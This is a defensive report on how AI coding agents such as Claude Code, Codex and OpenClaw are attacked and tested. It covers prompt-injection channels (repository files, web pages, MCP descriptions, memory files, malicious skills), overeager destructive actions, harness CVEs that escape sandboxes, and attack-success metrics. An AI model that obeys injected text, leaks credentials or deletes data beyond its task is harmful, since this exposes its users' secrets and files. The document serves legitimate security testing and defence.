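# Security of OpenClaw, Codex, Claude Code and similar agents under different defence configurations

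## What these agents are and what a defence configuration is

Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are AI agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools include a shell for running commands, a file editor and often a browser. People use these agents to write and fix software, handle messages and documents, and run errands on the web. An agent usually runs with the privileges of the person who started it. It also reads a lot of text written by other people, such as source code, web pages, bug reports and chat messages. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text may be able to influence how it uses those privileges.

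The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, context, memory and permission checks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build such systems, argues that many of the largest gains in reliability came from changing the harness rather than the model. Security also depends on the harness, because the harness controls which of the model's requests turn into actions.

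A defence configuration is the full set of protective settings in force during a run. It covers the approval rules, any classifiers that screen text or actions, the network policy, the limits on tools, and the sandbox. In a sandbox, the operating system, a container or a virtual machine limits what the agent's commands can read, write or contact.

### The three products

Anthropic's Claude Code runs the company's Claude models in a terminal, in code editors, in a desktop app and on the web. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when a user starts it in a folder, it can read the files there and run any command the user could run. At the start of each session, it loads standing instructions from CLAUDE.md and the first part of MEMORY.md, where it keeps notes from earlier work. Users can connect it to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for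 giving AI tools access to external data and functions. Input comes mainly from the person at the keyboard, but Anthropic's *Overview* lists other routes that a user can open: mentions in Slack, events from Telegram, Discord, iMessage or a webhook, and scheduled jobs triggered by GitHub events.

Codex is a family of agents from OpenAI. It includes a command-line program, a cloud service and an editor extension that share one harness, according to Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* says that a local session works on the user's own files inside a sandbox, while a cloud session works on a copy of the repository in an isolated environment. In both cases, commands have no network access by default. Codex also connects to Slack and GitHub, and a team can have it automatically review every pull request (a proposed change to a code base), which on a public project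 may come from a stranger.

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger and now belongs to a nonprofit foundation. According to OpenClaw's announcement of the foundation, Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, which is also a major donor, but still makes the technical decisions. The program is open source and works with models from many companies. A user runs it on a personal machine or a server, where a process called the Gateway connects the agent to chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and Slack. The agent can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages.

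People normally reach OpenClaw through chat. On most channels, an unknown person who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats must be on an allowlist. However, OpenClaw's *Security* notes that a few workspace channels trust every member by default. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls "delegated tool authority". By default, the agent runs commands on the host machine without a sandbox or approval prompts.

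### Agents that work through a screen

A terminal agent reads text and issues commands. A computer-use agent operates a graphical interface, as a person does. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click position or a series of keystrokes, and the harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. Some browser agents receive the page's text and structure instead of a screenshot, or in addition to one.

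The difference matters for defence because a reviewer can read a shell command and form some idea of what it will do, but can't interpret a click without seeing the screen it lands on. The operating system can also confine the process that runs a shell command. A browser, however, may be logged in to the user's accounts, so one click can send an email or approve a payment without any file leaving a sandboxed folder. Everything visible on a page, including comments and advertisements, can also reach the model.

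One product can act in both ways. Claude Code can operate the Chrome browser, and Codex gained built-in computer use in April 2026, according to *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A test that covers only the shell therefore misses part of what either product can do.

### One turn of the loop

Bolin's walkthrough of Codex shows how a turn proceeds, and the other two products follow the same pattern. If a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, for example, the harness first assembles a prompt containing the system's instructions, the list of tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, any standing instructions, the current folder and finally the user's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant.

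The model then produces either a final message or a tool call. Here it calls the shell to print the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model might next call a tool to edit the file. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a final message to the user, which ends the turn.

The harness adds every tool result to the same prompt as the user's request. It can label the result as tool output, but the model still reads one long sequence of text, and nothing in the agent loop prevents the model from following a sentence in a README as an instruction. Defences can act in five places.

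Model training is the first defence because it affects every query. A developer can train a model to ignore commands that appear in tool results, but the model may still follow a command phrased in a way that training did not cover.

The harness can screen a tool result before the next query, using a filter or classifier to remove suspicious text or mark it as untrusted. It can also limit what content comes in. By default, Codex answers web searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, though OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

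In action review, a person or a second model checks the agent's tool call before it is executed. In Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, a classifier checks most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Review matters most for actions that can't be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit, but no such copy exists for a change to a remote database.

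The sandbox limits what a command can access while it runs, regardless of the model's intent. Codex's prompt describes the sandbox to the model, but the operating system enforces it, so the limits would hold even without the description. However, Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

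The last component is the network policy, which determines which outside servers, if any, a running command may contact. It is often the final chance to stop an attack that aims to steal data.

The five do not work independently. Codex's optional second-model reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, and anything the sandbox permits runs without review. Widening the sandbox therefore means the reviewer checks fewer actions, even if the reviewer's settings stay the same.

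### Injection, overeager action and software flaws

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker sends instructions to the agent through a channel from which it accepts requests, for example by messaging someone's OpenClaw bot. OpenClaw's developers regard this as the usual kind of failure, in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead puts the instructions in a web page, file or code comment that the agent reads while working for its real user.

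Overeager action can cause harm without an attacker. For example, a user asks the agent to tidy up old test files, and it deletes a folder the user never mentioned because the folder looked unused. This can do as much damage as an attack. A sandbox or an approval rule may prevent it, but a filter that searches for planted instructions will not, because there are none.

An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in the harness's code, such as a permission check that misreads a file path. It exists regardless of how the model behaves, and the vendor can patch it. OpenClaw's maintainers treat prompt injection differently, closing reports of it without action unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. A product's list of published vulnerabilities can therefore leave out successful injections. Real attacks also combine prompt injection with software flaws. Injected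 text gets the model to issue a command, and a flaw lets that command run outside the sandbox.

### Four rates, with an example

Suppose a tester writes 20 attack scenarios and runs each five times, for 100 attempts. In 60 attempts, the model ignores the planted instructions. In each of the other 40, it proposes one dangerous action. The reviewer blocks 36 of these 40 actions, and the sandbox stops one of the remaining four. The other three achieve the attacker's goal, each in a different scenario.

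The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reached their goal. Here it is 3% by attempt and 15% by scenario (3 of 20). With the reviewer and sandbox off, the same model could have had an ASR of 40% by attempt.

The reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it let through, 4 of 40, or 10%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocked. If the agent also attempted 1,000 harmless actions during 50 legitimate tasks, and the reviewer blocked 30 of them, that rate is 3%. Even at that rate, false alarms make up 30 of the 66 actions the reviewer blocked, or nearly half. In daily use, where dangerous actions are far rarer, false alarms would make up a much larger share of blocked actions.

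Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes under the same settings. If it completes 46 of 50 tasks with the defences off and 41 with them on, utility falls from 92% to 82%. An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without a utility figure, because an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but also completes no legitimate tasks.

### What a test actually tests

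Each test evaluates a combination of a model, a harness version, a defence configuration and an environment. A product name does not fully specify any of them.

A defence configuration includes the choice of model. Claude Code lets the user switch models mid-session, and OpenClaw accepts models from many providers. OpenClaw's documentation recommends the strongest latest-generation model for security as well as quality, so its developers expect the choice to affect both.

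Harnesses change quickly. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that the September 2026 release changed OpenClaw's memory, skills, plugins and security features, so any earlier study examined different software. A plugin can also make OpenClaw run its loop in Codex's or Claude Code's harness instead of its own. The OpenClaw documentation advises users to check, when it matters, which harness ran.

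"Default settings" is also too vague to describe a configuration. Interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, but in earlier versions, whether they did depended on the customer's subscription plan. Codex recommends different settings for folders under version control than for other folders.

The environment is everything the agent runs in and can reach, including the operating system, files, accounts and network. It can force a change in configuration. For example, the Codex sandbox may fail to start inside a Docker container, which is a common way to run automated tests. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning Codex's own sandbox off. A tester who follows this advice measures Codex without one of its main defences and with live web search, which is on by default when Codex has full access.

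In a hypothetical example, two laboratories test Codex on 50 attempts in which a project file contains instructions to send a private file to an outside server. Laboratory A keeps the default sandbox and uses a test script that refuses every approval request. Laboratory B turns off the sandbox and approvals so that its runs can finish unattended.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and harness version | Same | Same |
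| Configuration | Default sandbox, network off, approvals refused | No sandbox, no approvals, network on |
| Environment | Same machine image and files | Same machine image and files |
| Model tried to send the file | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| File reached the attacker | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

Laboratory A reports an ASR of 0% and Laboratory B reports 40%. The fourth row shows that a new model does not explain the difference, since the model complied with the attacks equally often in both laboratories. A study that reports only final outcomes would not contain that row, and a reader who saw only the product name and the two percentages might suspect a careless test or a new model.

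Laboratory A's result of zero would not carry over to other attacks either. If the planted text had contained an instruction to make a subtle change to the project's own source code, the default sandbox would have allowed the edit without human approval, and both laboratories could have reported 40%.

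## Listing the ways hostile content reaches the agent

Both laboratories in the example above planted their text in a project file. An agent has many other input channels, so a tester starts by listing them. For each channel, the tester records who can write to it, when the agent reads it, what authority the harness gives the text and what harm can follow. The harm depends on the agent's tools as much as on the channel, because text in an email can trigger any tool the agent has.

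### Repository files and issues

On a public project, outsiders can write to repository files if a maintainer accepts their changes. Anyone with an account can usually post issues, comments and pull requests without approval.

The agent reads most files only when its task leads it to them, and the harness passes the contents to the model as tool output. Issue text that the agent fetches arrives the same way. But if the user has set up GitHub-triggered jobs in Claude Code or automatic pull-request reviews in Codex, a stranger decides when the agent reads the text, possibly with no user watching.

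The agent may then leak a private file, misuse an automated job's credentials, or make a harmful change to the code. A harmful change is hard to notice because editing code is the agent's normal work.

### Web pages, tool output and MCP servers

A web page can carry text from its owner, commenters and advertisers. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* also lists search results, emails, documents, attachments and pasted logs or code as untrusted. Pasted logs are easy to overlook because they arrive with the authority of the user who pasted them, even though a stranger may have written some of the lines.

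OpenClaw wraps external content in markers that label it as untrusted, but the markers don't stop the model from following instructions in that content. OpenClaw also strips special tokens that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn. Testers should record whether the wrapping is on for email hooks and scheduled jobs, because users can turn it off there, although OpenClaw advises against doing so in production.

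An MCP server gives the model both tool output and tool descriptions. The output, like a web page, can contain text written by outsiders, as when a server connected to a support desk returns customers' messages. The model reads the descriptions to decide when to call each tool, so a hostile description can influence it even if it never calls that tool. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) notes that agents may treat these descriptions as instructions, and cites earlier work on servers that change a description after the user has accepted the tool.

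### Screens

An attacker can target a screen-based agent with images, icons and layout, as well as the kind of text a terminal agent would read. A screenshot also omits information that a defence may need, such as where a button leads.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* by placing pop-ups on copies of ten real websites. Each looked like an ordinary request to verify, sign in or grant a permission, but its button led to a download or to a page the attacker controlled. One agent saw only screenshots and chose where to click by coordinates. The other also received a list of the page's interactive elements. An attack succeeded if the agent requested the file, typed into the attacker's sign-in form or granted the permission.

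Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 92.0% of runs against the screenshot agent and 89.3% against the other. The SnapGuard detector reduced these rates to 24.3% and 15.9%. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker revise each pop-up using feedback from the defence, the rates rose to 78.3% and 80.6%. A detector they trained on their own attack pages stopped every attack in the fixed set but raised false alarms on 38.9% and 76.7% of harmless pop-ups.

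Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so these percentages don't predict how Claude Code or Codex would perform. The screenshot doesn't show where the link leads, which is a problem for any defence that relies on screenshots alone, whatever model it protects.

Hostile content can also reach the agent without a pop-up. *MIRAGE* (2026) placed injections in user-generated content on mobile screens, such as might appear in a post or comment, and all five models tested were vulnerable. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) used decoy icons to draw clicks away from the correct target. This attack contains no written instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious sentences would miss it. The paper's examples include a misdirected click by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

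### Messages to OpenClaw

Anyone who passes OpenClaw's pairing and allowlist checks can ask the agent for something harmful. In a group, OpenClaw has separate settings for who may trigger the agent and whose messages are added to its context, so a member who can't trigger the agent may still supply text that it reads. A trusted contact may also forward a hostile file. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rates hidden instructions in documents and images sent through OpenClaw's messaging channels as a high-severity threat.

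Email is even more open, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. OpenClaw's Gmail hook gives each message its own session, which separates the conversations but leaves the agent's tools and file access unchanged. OpenClaw recommends sending untrusted mail to a dedicated reader agent with restricted tools. But by default any agent can message any other, so the user also has to restrict what the reader agent can pass to the main agent.

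These access rules work only if OpenClaw identifies the sender correctly. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 15 channel adapters, each with its own sender check, and attributes many of the resulting flaws to identity fields that a sender could change. An attacker can exploit these bugs without persuading the model to do anything. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and chat services, so private data from one chat can leak through another.

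### Persistent state

A hostile web page can influence the session in which the agent reads it. If text from the page ends up in the agent's persistent state files, it may also affect an unrelated task days later, because the harness reloads those files in later sessions.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at launch from the working folder and every folder above it. It loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent works with another file in that subfolder. By default, recent versions read AGENTS.md if the project has no CLAUDE.md. Teams share these files through version control, so anyone who can change the repository can change the agent's standing instructions. Claude Code asks for approval when a project's CLAUDE.md imports a file from outside the working folder, but the approval covers only the imports.

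In Claude Code, the model itself writes MEMORY.md, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of that file, whichever is shorter, into each later session. This feature is on by default in local sessions. An attacker who can't write to the user's disk can therefore try to get the model to save a malicious note. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps the memory files, so a planted note can outlast the record of how it got there.

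Persistent files can also carry more authority than a web page. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message, while a README arrives as tool output, so the same sentence may have more influence in CLAUDE.md than in a README. Codex similarly adds AGENTS.md to its prompt before the user's request.

Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and memory as context that the model is not guaranteed to follow. The model may fail to follow an instruction that an attacker plants there, but it may also fail to follow the user's own instruction forbidding dangerous actions. A tester should therefore not count the user's instruction as an enforced defence.

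Testing this channel takes at least two sessions, one to plant the text and one to see whether the agent acts on it. The tester also has to restore the files between runs, or one attack will contaminate the next. It also helps to check that the text reached the model. For example, Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md as it loads the file, so an attack hidden in one would fail, and the tester might wrongly credit the model. Claude Code has a hook that can log which instruction files load and why.

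### Skills as trusted guidance

A skill is usually a file of instructions called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts. The agent sees a short description and loads the rest if the skill seems useful for the task. The user chooses to install the skill, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw treats its text as a trusted source of instructions. A skill also gains whatever access the agent has, including its shell, files and messaging accounts. The security company Snyk (2026) reported that in February 2026, publishing on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old.

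A skill written without malicious intent can also bring in hostile text. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk (2026) found in *Technical Report* that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched content from third parties. They also flagged 2.9% for depending on outside addresses that could change the agent's behaviour at run time, though the two groups may overlap. One skill, for a social network called Moltbook, downloaded new versions of its own instructions every few hours. Reviewing such a skill before installation reveals little about what it will do later, because its operator can replace the instructions at any time.

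In *Trojan's Whisper*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious attack, which they call guidance injection. OpenClaw lets a skill add guidance files to the model's context at startup, before the user has asked for anything. The researchers wrote 26 skills whose guidance presented harmful practices as routine maintenance or good style. They then gave the agent vague requests, such as freeing disk space, and recorded whether it acted on the guidance. In one case the agent deleted a project's version history.

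The paper tests each skill with two prompts on six models, for 312 runs in total. OpenClaw ran with its default settings and had full access to a simulated developer's files. The paper gives two conflicting sets of results. Its abstract and conclusion report 52 prompts and an attack success rate between 16.0% and 64.2%, while its list of contributions reports 78 prompts and a rate of up to 89%. The first set fits the described design of 26 skills with two prompts each.

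Both ranges combine different kinds of success, so neither is a rate of stolen credentials or deleted files. For ten skills, success meant that the agent carried out a harmful action, for eight that it gave unsafe advice, and for the remaining eight that it inserted advertising or similar content. Results also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable, while attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only in the category of malicious package recommendations.

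Liu and colleagues also ran three scanners on the skills. Two flagged one skill each, and the third flagged none. Screening skills before installation may therefore miss harmful guidance written as ordinary advice. The researchers did not test whether a sandbox or approval rules would have contained the damage.

### How many ClawHub skills are malicious

Published counts range from less than 1% of skills to more than 10%, largely because researchers counted different things at different times.

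The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. A researcher validated each finding. The malicious skills included 335 that appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Their instructions told the user or agent to install malware, presented as a prerequisite, that could steal passwords and other private data. On 16 February, Koi raised its count to 824. ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills by then, so the share identified as malicious had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Koi didn't explain how it checked the additional skills.

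Beurer-Kellner and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills in early February, using fixed rules and language models. The scanner found an issue of some kind in 1,467 skills and a critical issue in 534. The team then checked some of the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. That is a minimum, because they didn't have time to check the rest. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies published under another name or account separately.

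Many of those 1,467 were skills with weaknesses such as careless handling of passwords, though Snyk calls them "malicious payloads" in the headline of its blog post. The scanner's prompt-injection check flagged only 2.6% of skills on ClawHub, but Snyk reports prompt injection in 36% of skills in the same headline.

| Source | Date (2026) | What it counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Early February | Malicious, each finding validated | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
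| Koi | 16 February | Malicious, after further scanning | 824 of over 10,700 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early February | Malicious, confirmed by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Early February | Critical issue, found by scanner | 534 of 3,984 | 13.4% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | Automated verdict of "malicious" | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% |

The last row doesn't establish that the danger fell. ClawHub introduced automated screening after the February reports, and Koc and colleagues examined the latest public versions of its skills at the end of May. They treat the labels as the registry's automated judgments rather than confirmed facts. The registry rated another 25,504 skills "suspicious", which can just mean that a legitimate skill has risky powers. Its three scanners rarely agreed, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one of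 them.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One retrieved its financial recommendations from a server its publisher controlled, so the publisher could change the agent's advice after installation. OpenClaw removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Even a correct count of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Antiy CERT, a security response team, traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found that 607 of the 703 malicious skills it collected from public ClawHub repositories relied on the same technique, a fake prerequisite. Testers who sample real malicious skills at random will therefore mostly test one attack, so they should choose examples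 by type instead.

### Tracing one request

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source library and asks an agent to summarise the repository. One file contains instructions for AI agents to send the developer's credentials to an outside server. The attack needs several steps to succeed, and a defence could stop it at any of them.

1. **The repository reaches the developer's machine.** The developer can open it in a disposable virtual machine that holds no credentials. The agent may still follow the text, but it will have nothing valuable to send.

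2. **The harness loads standing instructions.** If the text is in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, it may reach the model before the agent opens any other file. Claude Code can be set to load only instructions managed by the user's organisation, which would keep this file out at startup.

3. **The agent opens the file.** If the text is in an ordinary document, the harness adds it to the prompt as tool output. A filter could remove it or mark it as suspicious first.

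4. **The model decides what to do.** Training may lead it to ignore the text. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks in which success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent also hid the action from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone could have been higher.

5. **The agent tries to read the credentials.** An approval reviewer could notice that a summary doesn't require them. A sandbox could also block the attempt, but only if it restricts reading outside the project as well as writing.

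6. **The agent tries to send them.** A network policy could block the connection. In OpenClaw, the agent might send the data as a chat message instead, so the user would need to restrict the messaging tool too.

Summarising a local repository requires neither file changes nor network access for commands, so the developer can deny both for this task with little or no loss of utility.

The same file could cause the model to save a false note in memory, which would affect later sessions even after the developer had deleted the library. Restricting writes to the memory folder or checking its contents could prevent that. The text might also lead the agent to describe an unsafe library as safe. This requires no forbidden action, so a sandbox, network policy or action reviewer would have nothing to block. The remaining defences are a content filter, the model's own resistance to such text and a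 person who checks the agent's description against the code.

### Channels by product

| Channel | Who can write to it | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Project contributors | Read during a task | Read during a task | Read during a task |
| Issues and pull requests | Often anyone with an account | Fetched, or supplied by GitHub events | Fetched, or supplied by automatic reviews | Fetched through tools or skills |
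| Web pages | Site owners, commenters, advertisers | Web tools and Chrome | Indexed search by default, live pages in some settings | Search, fetch and browser tools |
| Screens | Anyone whose content is visible | Chrome | Built-in computer use | Browser tool |
| MCP servers | Server operators and people who write to their data | Connected servers | Connected servers | Connected servers |
| Persistent state | Users, contributors and the model | CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md | AGENTS.md | Files such as SOUL.md and MEMORY.md |
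| Skills | Publishers and any remote sources they use | Installed or project skills | Installed or project skills | ClawHub and local skills |
| Messages | Admitted senders and people whose content they forward | Slack and other optional channels | Slack | Chat apps, email hooks |

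## Checking for flaws in the product's own code

Most of the attacks described so far depend on how the model responds to hostile text. In some attacks, however, the harness runs a program, sends data or accepts a file before the model has read anything. Better model training doesn't prevent these attacks. An approval reviewer doesn't either, because the harness never submits the action for review. The sandbox may not help, because it often confines only the commands that the model requests.

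A test that consists only of planted instructions will miss these flaws. To find them, a tester has to check what the harness does on its own when it starts, opens a folder or updates a plugin, and whose files it trusts at that moment. Published advisories are a good place to start. Most identify a flaw by its CVE number, which refers to its entry in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities.

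### Settings that come with a project

When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, a dialog asks whether they trust the folder. The folder may contain a Claude Code settings file, which lets a team share one configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can change this file. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in how Claude Code handled these settings.

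The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, for example to reformat a file after each edit. A project could define a hook that ran at startup. The trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so the researchers expected a second prompt before the hook ran, but it ran without one once the user accepted the dialog. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning. The warning only protects people who read it, so it gives no protection in tests where a script accepts the dialog.

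The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, didn't require the user to accept anything. A project could list MCP servers, which Claude Code starts by running a command, and mark them as approved in its own settings. Claude Code treated this as the user's approval and ran the command before the user had answered the trust dialog. The flaw affected versions before 1.0.111, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey that checked the entry in the US vulnerability database. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval whatever the project's settings contain.

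The third, CVE-2026-21852, let a project's settings redirect the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. Claude Code sent several of these requests before the user had answered the dialog, and each one carried the user's API key, the credential for the account. The damage could extend beyond one developer, because keys in the same Anthropic workspace share access to its files. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with a stolen key could obtain copies even of files that the service marked as not downloadable. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65 by holding back all requests until the user accepts the dialog.

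Tenable (2026), another security company, found a related mistake in the GitHub Action that runs Claude Code in automated jobs. The action automatically approved every MCP server that a project defined. When a job handles a pull request, the project files come from the person proposing the change, who may be a stranger. If a privileged user triggered the job, the stranger's server started with access to the job's secrets. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.78 of the action, which is numbered separately from Claude Code.

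### GitSpawn

Coding agents often run Git, the standard version-control program, as soon as they open a folder, so that they can tell the model which files have changed. Git reads some of its settings from the folder, and a few of those settings can contain commands. An attacker who prepares the folder can therefore run code with the user's privileges when the agent opens it. The security company Manifold published this flaw on 1 September 2026 under the name GitSpawn.

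*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, compares the published accounts with the vendors' responses. The attacker's command runs outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt, because the harness starts Git itself. The attack works only if the folder arrives with its Git settings intact, for example in a zip archive or on a shared drive. Cloning a repository from a hostile address doesn't copy those settings.

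Code editors had the same problem years earlier. VS Code's developers solved it in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. As paddo reads it, Anthropic fixed it more narrowly, by having Claude Code remove dangerous settings at each point where it calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git must then remove them too.

The flaw's history in Claude Code fits that reading. The security company Sonar described the flaw in April 2026 and listed it as fixed in version 2.0.71. In June, Manifold reported the same problem, and Anthropic patched it in version 2.1.196. In July, Manifold reported a second route, through a cloud review command that Anthropic had added after the original fix. This route was still open in version 2.1.252 on 1 September.

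Shortly afterwards, paddo tested Claude Code version 2.1.259 with a harmless script that would leave a mark if it ran. Git triggered the script when run on its own, but Claude Code didn't, so the first route was closed, at least in the non-interactive mode tested. The test didn't cover the cloud review.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in Codex 0.131.0 and issued three CVEs. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also received a patch. Three other agents, Qwen Code, Grok Build and Hermes, had no patch at the time of Manifold's report.

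Misplaced trust in project files can also defeat a sandbox. A sandboxed command can usually write to the project folder. If it changes a settings file there and a program outside the sandbox later applies the changed settings, the attacker's code runs on the host even though the sandbox enforced all its rules. A tester should therefore check which files a run has changed and which programs on the host will read them, because watching only for a direct escape would miss this attack.

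### Plugin4Shell

A plugin marketplace can review one version of a plugin and pin it, so that agents install only that version. The pin is a hash, a 40-character code that identifies an exact snapshot of the plugin's files. *Plugin4Shell* reports a flaw that meant Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could all install something other than the pinned version. It was published by AIR, the security company that discovered the flaw.

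*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), an article on The Next Web, reports that the agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check what they received. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code after the review, and the agent would still report a clean install of the approved version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct code but could then be made to install a different version. The user didn't have to click anything. AIR notes that no marketplace can fix the flaw, so users have to update the agent itself.

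Claude Code has checked the pin properly since version 2.1.179, and Codex since 0.146.0. As of 21 September 2026, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A tester who uses plugins should record the hash of the files on disk, because these agents failed to verify the hash in the marketplace listing.

### Flaws that start with an injection

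Other flaws in the harness matter only after hostile text has influenced the model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24053* (2026) describes a mistake in how Claude Code checked commands written for zsh, a common shell, which let a command write files outside the working folder without a permission prompt. To exploit it, an attacker needed a user who ran zsh and a way to get text into the model's context. A lab that tested only on other shells would not have found the flaw, however many injections it tried.

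At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers showed attacks on automated agent workflows from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could begin with a single malicious GitHub issue. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), the attack on Claude Code used prompt injection to run code and steal credentials. Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316. Google and OpenAI also released mitigations, but organisations with similar default configurations may still be exposed.

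OpenClaw's channel adapters also had sender-identity flaws, which Suwansathit and colleagues found. The adapters wrongly assumed that a field supplied with a message proved who had sent it.

| Flaw | What the product wrongly trusted | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Startup hooks | One general consent as permission to run a project's commands | Clearer warning in Claude Code, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | A project's approval of its own MCP servers | Fixed in Claude Code 1.0.111 |
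| CVE-2026-21852 | A project's choice of server, before the user had decided | Fixed in Claude Code 2.0.65 |
| GitHub Action flaw | MCP servers defined in a stranger's pull request | Fixed in version 1.0.78 of the action |
| GitSpawn | Git settings supplied with a folder | Fixed in Codex 0.131.0; main route closed in Claude Code 2.1.196, cloud-review route open in 2.1.252 |
| Plugin4Shell | Downloaded plugin code, without checking it against the pin | Fixed in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0; no fix for Copilot by 21 September 2026; none planned for Gemini CLI |
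| CVE-2026-24053 | Its own reading of zsh commands | Fixed in Claude Code, February 2026 or earlier |

### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win money by demonstrating previously unknown flaws in widely used products. The Berlin event of 14 to 16 May 2026 was the first with a category for coding agents. The listed targets in that category were Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so the results do not cover OpenClaw.

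The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, required each attack to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and to use the agent in a common coding task. It had to end with the contestant's code running outside the agent's sandbox and permission limits. Each product ran in its default configuration on Windows 11 or macOS.

The rules excluded jailbreaks and other model outputs that didn't cross a security boundary. They also excluded modes that skip permission checks, misuse of intended features, and third-party extensions or MCP servers that weren't bundled with the product. Laboratory B's attack in the first section's example would not have qualified, because the laboratory had turned off the sandbox and approvals. Persuading an agent to make a subtle malicious change to a project's code wouldn't have qualified either if the default settings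 allowed the edit.

If an entry succeeded on stage but used a flaw that was already known, the organisers recorded a "collision" rather than a full win and usually paid less. The table combines the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

| Target | Entries | Full wins | Collisions | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
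| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Fewer attacks on Claude Code than on Codex counted as full wins, but this doesn't show that Claude Code was safer. All three attacks on it worked on stage, as did the one on Anthropic's desktop app, which the organisers judged in the same category on the second day. In the first Claude Code collision, Anthropic already knew about the bug, but it was still exploitable in the version on stage. Childs reports that another colliding entry overlapped with an earlier attempt at the contest. The order of the attempts was random, so a different draw could have turned a collision into a win.

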